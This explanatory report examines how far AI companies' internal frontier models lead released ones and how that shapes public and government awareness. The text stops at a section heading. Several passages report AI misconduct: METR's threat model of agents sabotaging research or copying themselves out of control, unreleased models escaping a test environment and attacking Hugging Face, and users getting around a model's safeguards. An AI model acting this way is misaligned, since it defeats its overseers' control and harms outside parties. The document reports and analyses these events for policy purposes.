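# Public and government awareness of AI progress when the strongest models stay internal

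## Internal models and how outsiders learn of them

A company that builds a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, uses the model before anyone else can. Its engineers write code and its researchers plan experiments with it, sometimes for months, while customers, journalists and legislators still use the previous one. Some models are never released. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and it finished its speech generator Voice Engine in late 2022, more than a year before making it public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects these cases from company statements. It also includes a case based only on an employee's word. In a press interview, an employee of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, recalled having a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

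The delay matters because most people judge AI by the products they can try. Policymakers who rely on those products are using outdated evidence of what AI can do, and the company holds the information needed to tell how outdated it is.

### From training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, passed through the usual stages, though they overlapped more than a diagram would suggest.

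The company first pretrains a large neural network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most of the other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Pretraining leaves staff with a raw predictor and its log-perplexity, a score that measures how badly the model predicts text kept out of its training, so lower is better. The score is a weak guide to ability. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it misses at least half of the picture, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own figures despite being almost three years apart. At this point, the research staff know that the model exists but can only guess at much of what it will do, and people outside the company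 usually don't know that it exists.

Post-training makes the predictor useful. The company rewards the model for finishing tasks (reinforcement learning) and trains it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Much of the ability that users would notice can come from this stage. Mowshowitz credits post-training, and the shift to models that reason through a problem before answering, with almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The training teams also begin to learn what the model can do during this stage. Astra was still being trained close to its launch, and OpenAI interrupted part of that training in August 2026 after a safety incident with other models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026), a Greek report on the launch.

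Staff then start using the model in their work. Depending on the company, everyone may have access or only a few teams. Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover many of a model's abilities through this use, before anyone has tested for them systematically. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote two days after the launch that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and that it had let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post, which doesn't say when staff first got the model. The productivity claim is Sottiaux's own, and no outside measurement supports it.

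Politicians and regulators in Washington were among the first outsiders to see Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave them a demonstration, and OpenAI chose what they saw. The public learned of the model from The Information, a technology news outlet, which cited three people familiar with the plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* then brought the story to a wider readership, when OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sell the model as GPT-6. Readers of those reports learned that Astra existed and was supposed to coordinate many agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) for hours or days.

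A smaller group learned more through safety testing. OpenAI's own evaluators measured the model, and the US government reviewed it before release. The government review was voluntary, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, although The Decoder had expected a framework that would require official approval. The review can give officials access for up to 30 days. The White House has not published the rules, so the public cannot tell what the reviewers look for. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety policy. This means that, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach that level.

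The public had this final verdict for two days before the launch. On 3 September reporters attended a closed briefing, and OpenAI had already sent its launch materials to at least one outlet (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The same day, OpenAI began releasing the model in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Once ordinary users have a model, anyone can try it on problems the company did not choose. Until then, nearly everything outsiders believe about it comes from the company, from a government that says little, or from people who talk to reporters.

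### Terms, and two cases that strain them

*Internal deployment* is a company's use of a model for its own work, such as coding and AI research, whether or not the company releases the model. Stix and colleagues define it more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Under their definition, a model is no longer internally deployed once it is released, even though staff continue to use it and may have a version with fewer restrictions.

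An *unreleased model* is a trained model that people outside the company cannot use, even if they have heard of it. It is also an *undisclosed model* if nobody outside knows that it exists. In a *limited release*, only chosen customers, partners or agencies can use the model. If an outside evaluator has a model for a few weeks only to measure it, the case is borderline, but the model is best counted as unreleased until somebody outside can use it for other purposes. The *public frontier* is the set of the most capable models that the general public can use on a given date.

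The *release lag* is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. The *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the public frontier on the same date. A group's *awareness gap* is the difference between what AI systems can do and what the group thinks they can do. This gap can be wide even for a model that anyone can use, if few people in the group have tried it.

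A company can disclose that a model exists long before it discloses what the model can do. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, but it planned to hold that model back for months while it sold GPT-5. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, uses the case to argue that the real frontier had moved out of public sight. The model was no longer undisclosed, though it was still unreleased. But the announcement gave outsiders only one result in one subject, and they could infer little from it about the model's other abilities, such as its skill at breaking into computers.

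Disclosure also depends on the audience. After Altman's demonstration, some people in Washington knew about Astra, but others knew of it only if they had read the leak. Sometimes the public learns of a result but not which model was used. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, and credited Claude, the company's model. The proof awaited verification, and the announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Readers of the announcement could not tell whether paying customers had access to the same ability.

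The other awkward case is a model released in a weakened version, such as Astra. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse advanced cybersecurity requests, such as finding unknown flaws that an attacker could use, and promised less restricted access to selected professionals who defend computer systems. According to InfoCom, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, compared with 5.5% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42% on another, compared with 30%. Ordinary users presumably cannot reproduce those results, since the public version refuses such work.

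Whether Astra counts as released depends on the version and the ability. The public version is part of the public frontier in mathematics and office work, while the version for defenders is in limited release. Developers also commonly experiment with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request. Stix and colleagues note that companies keep such models from the public to prevent misuse. A count of released models would miss these distinctions. Unlike with the 2025 mathematics model, OpenAI published its assessment of the ability it restricted in Astra, so people who cannot use that ability can still know about it.

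### Why companies hold models back

Companies most readily cite safety in public. OpenAI said that Astra's cyber abilities called for stronger safeguards, and it used the early Voice Engine for safety research. Cost can be another reason. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that a GPT-4 query cost a few cents, but systems that work for hours need far more computing power. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of it a day at customer prices, according to company figures in Liberty, and few customers would pay that much. Companies also fear that a rival with access to a model could train its own on the answers or use the model to speed up its work. Finally, a model that accelerates AI research is worth more to its owner while competitors lack it, which is the advantage Sottiaux described. Stix and colleagues expected this motive to grow until it outweighed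 the income from selling access, because a company that could automate its researchers might go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives, because a company protecting a lead can often cite a genuine safety concern as well.

### How researchers first stated the problem

At the start of 2025, the large AI companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before its public launch. That January, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised this approach. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, and it had done such testing itself. It argued that crash tests suit cars because the buyer is the person most at risk, whereas a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

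METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. That danger begins with training and persists even if the company never uses the model. Employees could secretly misuse the model. And agents could pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotage research or copy themselves to hardware outside the company's control, possibly during training. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent any of these. The danger from agents was the most speculative of the three in 2025, but it became less so in the summer of 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, as InfoCom recounts.

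METR also argued that people have a right to understand what is coming so that they can have a say or prepare. Its example was an image generator without safeguards. People who know that such a model can make a photorealistic picture of any scene can treat pictures with suspicion and are harder to fool. METR accepted that secrecy about a model gives some protection against thieves, so it asked for less than full openness. It wanted companies to publish how they decide to build and use stronger models, and to disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly, much as security researchers may wait before they announce a software flaw. It also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public could find out if a company broke its own rules.

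Three months later, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the first full statement of the problem, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is also the source of the early cases above. Stix and colleagues argued that internal models may differ from released ones in their safeguards, in who has access to them (including other AI systems) and in what they do, especially research on the next model. They warned that if each model helped build a better one, a company could gain great economic and political power before outsiders noticed, leaving society no time to prepare.

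Stix and colleagues were reasoning largely from incentives, and they were open about how little evidence they had. They found no public information on what internal systems had permission to do. Their forecast that companies might taper off public releases has not come true so far, at least for Astra, which OpenAI put on sale despite its "Critical" rating. The research advantage they predicted does match what OpenAI's staff now describe. The report also found that many existing and proposed laws used the word "deploy" broadly enough to cover internal use, which California has since addressed directly in its AI law, SB 53.

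### The position in late 2026

Companies now acknowledge that they have stronger internal models, so outsiders no longer have to infer it. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* credited a mathematical result to "an unreleased research version of Claude". Around the time of Astra's government review, Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon, NDTV Profit reported.

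OpenAI went further on 22 November, when Pachocki published log-perplexity scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5, including an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to the scores but left out the internal model. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. Two days after the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) claimed, citing unnamed sources, that both companies have models far more powerful than their products.

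AI companies normally guard such scores as trade secrets, and no other laboratory's scores are available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki conceded that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position and judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. But OpenAI computed the scores itself, on text from its own codebase, and a legislator cannot tell from a log-perplexity score whether the model can run a research project or attack a power grid. The companies' admissions establish that stronger models exist, but not what those models can do or how long staff have been using them.

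## How far internal models are ahead of released ones

For a few models, including Claude Mythos Preview, enough dates are public to work out how long the company had them first. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, is dated 7 April, so outsiders waited 42 days to learn what the model could do. They could not use anything like it until 9 June, fifteen weeks after the first internal use, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class. Fable 5 blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers the same model without those blocks, as Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners.

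Anthropic's lead over the public was therefore six weeks for knowledge and fifteen weeks for general use, and for hacking it had not ended by June. Estimates of how far internal models are ahead often combine such figures, confusing the release lag with the capability gap, and both with an insider's information advantage, which is everything relevant that an employee knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't. Much of that advantage is unrelated to test scores.

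Any of these can change without the others. If a rival releases an equally good model, the capability gap closes, even though the company's own model remains unreleased. If the company publishes test results, its employees lose much of their information advantage, but customers still can't use the model. There can even be a gap without any lag, because a company's staff could get more out of a released model than its customers do by letting it compute for longer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra computing power at the time of use can make a model far more able than its training alone would suggest. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work such as AI research, even when customers can use it too.

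### What the estimates measure

The figure of 2.5 months comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They imagine that Buck, who drafted the post, can either have a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know n months from now, or join a frontier AI company and learn what its employees learn. They ask which n would make the two equally useful to him for making AI go well. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months. He reports that the company staff he asked had a similar median view, but he isn't very sure of the number and would like somebody to run a proper survey.

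Buck's figure of 2.5 months is a guess about the value of inside information, not a measurement of how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The outsider in his comparison is Buck himself, who often talks to researchers at these companies and hears the rumours. The figure would presumably be much larger for a legislator. He ranks knowledge of safety training and company attitudes first, model capabilities second, and algorithms last. He doubts that employees now learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies tend to release their models fairly soon after training and testing them.

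Employees also have incomplete information. A researcher at OpenAI has to wait for news of Anthropic's models like everyone else, and companies keep some secrets from their own staff. Buck guesses that a technical employee's access closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Employees can also misjudge what they do see. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's staff claimed that it had independently made major research contributions, but the claims did not hold up when the company investigated them, according to passages from its model card reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

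*Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, comes closer to estimating a capability gap. It puts undisclosed models at top companies "about two months ahead of the public frontier" as of early 2026, but doesn't explain how the institute arrived at this number. Its one dated example is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That lag is twice the institute's figure and from a year earlier. The two-month estimate is weak support for Buck's 2.5, because the numbers describe different things and neither comes with test scores from an unreleased model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues are more guarded about the release lag in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, giving a range of weeks or months, with at least six weeks for Mythos Preview before its announcement.

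The older lags are longer, and their length depends on where the count starts. Buck and Anders count about seven months for GPT-4, from the end of pretraining to the public release in March 2023. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) counts six, from the time OpenAI's staff could use the model. Both can be right, since a company needs some time after pretraining to make a model usable for its staff.

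Buck and Anders put the gap at ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They count from November 2023, when rumours of a project called Q* were circulating, to September 2024. But Q* was a research project, and OpenAI's staff may have had nothing as good as o1 for most of that time. The end date is also debatable, because OpenAI released only a preview and a small version in September. Counting to the full o1's release in December would give thirteen months. Their four-month figure for o3 is too short, because they count from the announcement, and OpenAI must have had the model before then.

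These cases suggest that lags have shortened since GPT-4, but they are only a handful of models whose dates happened to become public, and not all of them fit the trend. In August 2025, Acharya and Delaney wrote that each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still spent months inside its company before release.

### Converting months into ability

How much a lag of 2.5 months matters depends on how quickly models improve. One way to measure the gap is by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. If horizons double every D months and the best internal model is L months ahead on the same curve, its horizon is 2^(L/D) times that of the best public model.

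*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the measurements that METR updated in 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so four months is a reasonable round value for D. The seven-month column below uses METR's older estimate, and the two-month column is a hypothetical case in which progress speeds up further.

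| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

If the best public model can do ten-hour tasks half the time and task length doubles every four months, an internal model 2.5 months ahead can do tasks of about fifteen hours at the same success rate. If task length doubles every two months, the same lead puts the internal model at about twenty-four hours. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio between the two models' task lengths, so it widens the gap more when the lag is long. GPT-4's seven-month lag would have meant a ratio of two at the old doubling time of seven months, but would mean a ratio of about eleven at a doubling time of two months.

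The gap looks less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The trend for models without this kind of reasoning was 6 points a year. Multiplying the yearly rate by the lag gives the gap between internal and released models. At 14 points a year, lags of 2.5, 7 and 10 months produce gaps of 2.9, 8.2 and 11.7 points. At 6 points a year, the gaps are 1.3, 3.5 and 5 points. A three-month lag in 2026 therefore put a company as far ahead of the public as a seven-month lag did at the earlier rate.

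Three points is roughly the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart. It is also about the margin of error in a single score. Epoch puts Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Even an outsider who could run an internal model through every benchmark might be unable to tell a lead of 2.5 months from noise, though a lead of seven months would be much easier to see.

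### Checking the arithmetic against real releases

These calculations assume that a model is as capable on its first day of internal use as on the day of its release. Post-training between those dates can improve the model a great deal, so the results probably overstate how capable it is when staff first use it. The calculations also assume that progress is smooth and that internal progress follows the public curve.

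The gap can be much larger than a smooth trend implies, as it was before GPT-4's release. Epoch scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and the mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model ChatGPT's users had before GPT-4, at 113.0. Shortly before the release, then, OpenAI's staff were using a model about 13 points better than the one the public had. That is nearly four times the 3.5 points implied by seven months of progress at 6 points a year. The trend starts with GPT-4, so it leaves out the jump that GPT-4 made.

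For o3, the release lag gives a better estimate of the gap. When OpenAI announced o3 in December, the best public model was o1, at 142.7. The version of o3 released in April scored 147.1, so the gap was 4.4 points if the December version was as good. Four months of progress at 14 points a year would be 4.7 points. However, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, about two weeks before o3 went on sale. That closed almost half of the gap, although OpenAI's release lag stayed the same. Similarly, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had been on sale for more than six weeks and scored less than a point below it.

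A lead in months doesn't convert neatly into ECI points, even when both can be measured. Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and found that the best open models in 2026 were four months behind on average and 8 points lower. At the trend of 14 points a year, a four-month gap should be less than 5 points. The America First Policy Institute's two months could therefore mean a little over 2 points on the trend, or 4 points if internal and public models differ the way closed and open ones do. Since the ECI averages over many subjects, the lead in one of them, such as hacking, could be much larger than either number.

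If companies published scores for their internal models, outsiders could compare them directly with the scores of released models and skip most of this arithmetic. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report results on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, along with any sudden advance in a field such as cyber-offence. They also want companies to disclose how their internal models relate to the released ones and what share of internal computing goes to them. They suggest new scores after each major internal update and at least every 90 days. Anthropic already has an internal version of the ECI, according to a correction in the Mythos system card. But Charnock and colleagues concede that the benchmarks they recommend are hard to run reliably and may soon be too easy for the best models.

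### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

Competition is the main reason to expect short lags. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because nobody else was close to it. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's lead has shrunk too far for it to do that again, and they expect the insider's advantage to shrink for a while as companies hurry to release. In Epoch's list of models, OpenAI raised the highest public score four times between December 2025 and April 2026, about six weeks apart. Frequent releases don't prove that lags are short, though, because a company that spent five months preparing each model could still release one every six weeks if it worked on several at once.

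Many AI researchers nevertheless expected companies to start keeping their best models internal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 came from a search of the literature on self-improving AI, eight from conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were at universities. One of the interview questions was whether companies would sell a model that could significantly speed up AI research or keep it to themselves.

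The paper counts the answers in two ways. According to its abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees thought systems with advanced coding or research abilities would be "increasingly reserved for internal use" by companies or governments. The results section counts only the 20 who addressed the question clearly. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend. Field and colleagues don't reconcile the two counts. The abstract's wording is looser, since a company can reserve more of its models for internal use and still sell many, which may explain some of the difference. The lower figure is safer to cite because it is based on answers to the question the interviewer asked.

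Researchers who expected secrecy gave mostly commercial reasons. In 12 interviews, they argued that a company would not give competitors a tool that would speed up their work. In 10, they said that computing power is limited and a company must choose between using it for customers and using it for its own research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries, a return that few customers could match. In six, they raised the danger that others would copy or misuse the model.

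The case for release was also largely about money. In 10 interviews, researchers said companies need revenue and have to keep investors happy. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and holding a model back is expensive. Participants in seven interviews brought up government intervention, which one company researcher imagined as an FBI raid. A few participants argued that outside customers, who know their own fields best, would find valuable uses that an AI company would miss, or that secrets leak anyway.

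The study deserves limited weight as a forecast. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who agree to talk for an hour about AI that automates AI research have probably thought about it more than their colleagues. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, and no second person checked them. The team had Claude classify each transcript to count who expected what. Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus among AI researchers. The reasons are more useful than the percentages, since companies can act on several of them at once.

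One doctoral student in the study predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Roughly that happened in 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, not a large model and its imitation, but Anthropic still sells the restricted version while only a few partners have the full one. According to the America First Policy Institute, the restrictions on Fable cover AI research as well as hacking and biology. If so, the public gets a model that is weaker at AI research, the ability the interviews were about. A release lag measured to the launch of Fable 5 would be short, but it would leave out the abilities that Anthropic held back.

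Safety measures also add stages before release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that several models in the first five months of 2026 went only to selected organisations. The America First Policy Institute supports such programmes but thinks they probably widen the gap between internal and external models. If models improve by 14 ECI points a year, the full 30 days of the US government's voluntary review would widen the gap by about one point if the company didn't use the time for its own testing.

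A government can reopen the gap after a release has closed it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly because users had found a way around the safeguards. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and the department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Because GPT-5.5 Pro remained on sale, the highest ECI score among publicly available models fell by less than one point. The drop would have been much larger if Anthropic had been far ahead of its rivals.

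Research automation could lengthen the lag more than any of these holds. Buck and Anders expect the competitive pressure to reverse if one company's models speed up its research so much that it pulls clearly ahead. That company could then stop worrying about rivals and use its best models to develop their successors. The evidence that this had begun by spring 2026 was mixed. Charnock and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but the figure comes from Anthropic itself. In the Mythos model card, Anthropic attributes the research gains it could identify to people working without much help from AI, but says it can't publish the details that would prove this.

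The capability gap could widen even if competition reduces the lag before public release. Suppose rivals force a company to cut its lag from 2.5 months to two, while automated research shortens the doubling time for time horizons from four months to two. The company's internal model would then have twice the time horizon of its public one, up from about one and a half times.

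## Whether hidden models make outsiders misjudge AI progress

Outsiders can allow for the gap between AI companies' internal models and the weaker ones they sell if they know roughly how large it is. Whether they misjudge AI progress therefore depends on what they know. Awareness of AI progress can mean knowing that a particular model exists, what it can do, what its owner uses it for, or how fast models in general are improving.

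People often learn one of these without the others. For example, the public learned from Sottiaux's post what OpenAI had used Astra for, but the post included no measurement of how well Astra did the work. People can also underestimate or overestimate how capable AI is, and the same people can underrate what the best model can do while overrating how quickly it will change their working lives.

### The argument in four premises

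The case that internal models leave society misinformed needs all of the following:

1. AI companies keep their best models to themselves for a time.
2. Outsiders judge the state of AI by the models they can use.
3. Important decisions depend on that judgement.
4. Nothing else corrects it.

Acharya and Delaney write that while policymakers debate chatbots and deepfakes, the dangers of internal models are "invisible to the public, policymakers, and third-party auditors". Stix and colleagues similarly think outsiders working from public evidence will find it impossible to say with confidence how companies use their internal systems or how risky those systems are.

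The release lags described above support the first premise, although a company may publish a model's abilities well before it sells access to the model. Mythos Preview's test results were public for nine weeks during which almost nobody could use a model of its class. It is harder to determine whether the other premises are true.

### What the public and Congress go by

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so they can't be judging AI by their own use of them. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 51% said they did not use chatbots. Only 18% were extremely or very confident in using one. Yet 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, though the comparison is slightly loose because Pew dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, the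 most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%.

By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). If chatbot use had not changed much since February, at least 15% of adults used no chatbot and still thought AI was moving too fast. Those people got their sense of its speed from the news, from work or from other people. But someone can think AI is developing too fast and still badly underestimate its pace.

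Other polls measure familiarity with names and terms. In a Caltech survey of registered voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI, compared with at least 92% for each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans what "LLM" stands for, 34% correctly answered large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Daily AI users did only slightly better, at 41%. The journalist Taylor Lorenz objected, fairly, that people can use the product without knowing the abbreviation. None of these figures measures what people think the best models can do, which is the belief the argument is about.

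The evidence on Congress is mostly expense records and anecdotes. Gizmodo reports that CNBC counted $113,740 in House spending on named AI vendors over twelve months, 88% of it on ChatGPT. That is about $260 for each voting member. The true total is almost certainly higher, because the count leaves out the Senate, free accounts and AI tools bundled into larger contracts. The POPVOX Foundation, which helps legislatures adopt technology, told AEI, a think tank, that the picture was "really mixed" because every office makes its own rules.

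The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found lawmakers and staff using chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. One of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff had pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of the annual defence bill. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. Legislators' offices therefore have first-hand experience of AI, but it comes from using released products for office work. A staffer who has a chatbot summarise letters learns very little about whether the same model could break into a bank's network.

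Members of Congress have worried about a model that few of them can have used. An article posted by Rep. Min's office describes a meeting of House members at which many fretted openly about Mythos and its apparent ability to get past the defences of banks and government agencies. They were relying on what the company had announced. This is only one example, though, and it involves a model that the company chose to publicise and whose danger is easy to picture. The members would probably not have discussed an internal model that was unusually good at designing training experiments.

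### Where forecasts went wrong

Forecasts test people's beliefs better because they commit people to numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The public group comes mostly from engaged participants in earlier studies, so it may be better informed than the average voter, even though it is reweighted to match the US population.

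Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the panel predicted scores on a set of very hard programming problems. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 in which the panel predicted the time horizon at an 80% success rate. This is shorter than the usual 50% horizon because the model has to be more reliable. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares these and other forecasts with what happened.

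| What they forecast | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Medians: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
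| Best score on FrontierMath, mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

The programming result is uncertain because the set had only fifteen problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, but only two of those had not been solved by the earlier models, and the institute warns that its overall ability had grown less than the score suggests. Todd gives a higher result, 53% by the end of 2025. On either figure, the experts' forecast was about five years too late.

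Todd has a stake in the scoring because he sits on the panel and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so fast progress supports his view. He does count his own wrong forecasts, most of which also underestimated progress. By his count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Nearly everyone was wrong about mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one, but mathematicians have not yet validated the proof.

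Superforecasters have even had to forecast when AI would beat them on a test of forecasting. In February 2026, Good Judgment, the company that sells their work, published *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), which objected to describing their view as "bullish". In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had already matched them, and in September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a forecasting tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

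Forecasters erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, graded more than 400 people's forecasts for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a hacking test, rose faster than the group expected, while public concern about AI grew more slowly. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that some of its staff, who ranked near the top overall, had expected too much progress on tests of software engineering and AI research.

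### How much of the error hidden models explain

A steady release lag should not make forecasts like these less accurate. If companies always release their models three months late, the public frontier follows the same curve as the internal one, three months behind. Someone who extends the public curve will then predict public results correctly without knowing anything about internal models. The panel was forecasting public results, so most of its error must have come from misjudging the speed of progress that was already public.

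The differences between the groups support the same conclusion. Asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Few people in any group can have had access to unreleased models, so most of this nine-year gap, which is far longer than a lag of two or three months, must come from how they interpret the evidence everyone has.

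Hidden models can still distort short-range forecasts, as the survey's time-horizon question shows. When the survey opened, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, but METR did not publish its measurement of the model's 80% horizon, 3.1 hours, until 8 May, so most panellists started from a figure about half as high as it should have been. They expected the horizon to grow by a factor of about 2.3 by the end of the year, which implies the older pace of a doubling every seven months. At the recent pace of a doubling every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 4.3 over the same period.

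Correcting either the starting point or the growth rate would have roughly doubled the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. With the right starting point and their own growth rate, they would have forecast 7.0 hours; with the old starting point and the recent growth rate, 6.4 hours. Todd, who forecast six hours, thought in October that he was on track. The missing measurement contributed about as much to the experts' error as the misjudged growth rate. It mattered this much because one model had jumped well ahead of the others just before the survey. It would matter less in a forecast reaching several years ahead, because only errors in the growth rate compound.

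Insiders have forecast AI progress better than outsiders, which is the strongest sign that seeing hidden models helps. Todd suggests adding up to a year when company leaders say something will happen in six months, a rule that would have beaten most outside forecasters. But leaders also have a financial interest in optimism, and when progress is fast, optimists look well informed even if they have no inside knowledge.

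### Decisions that two months could change

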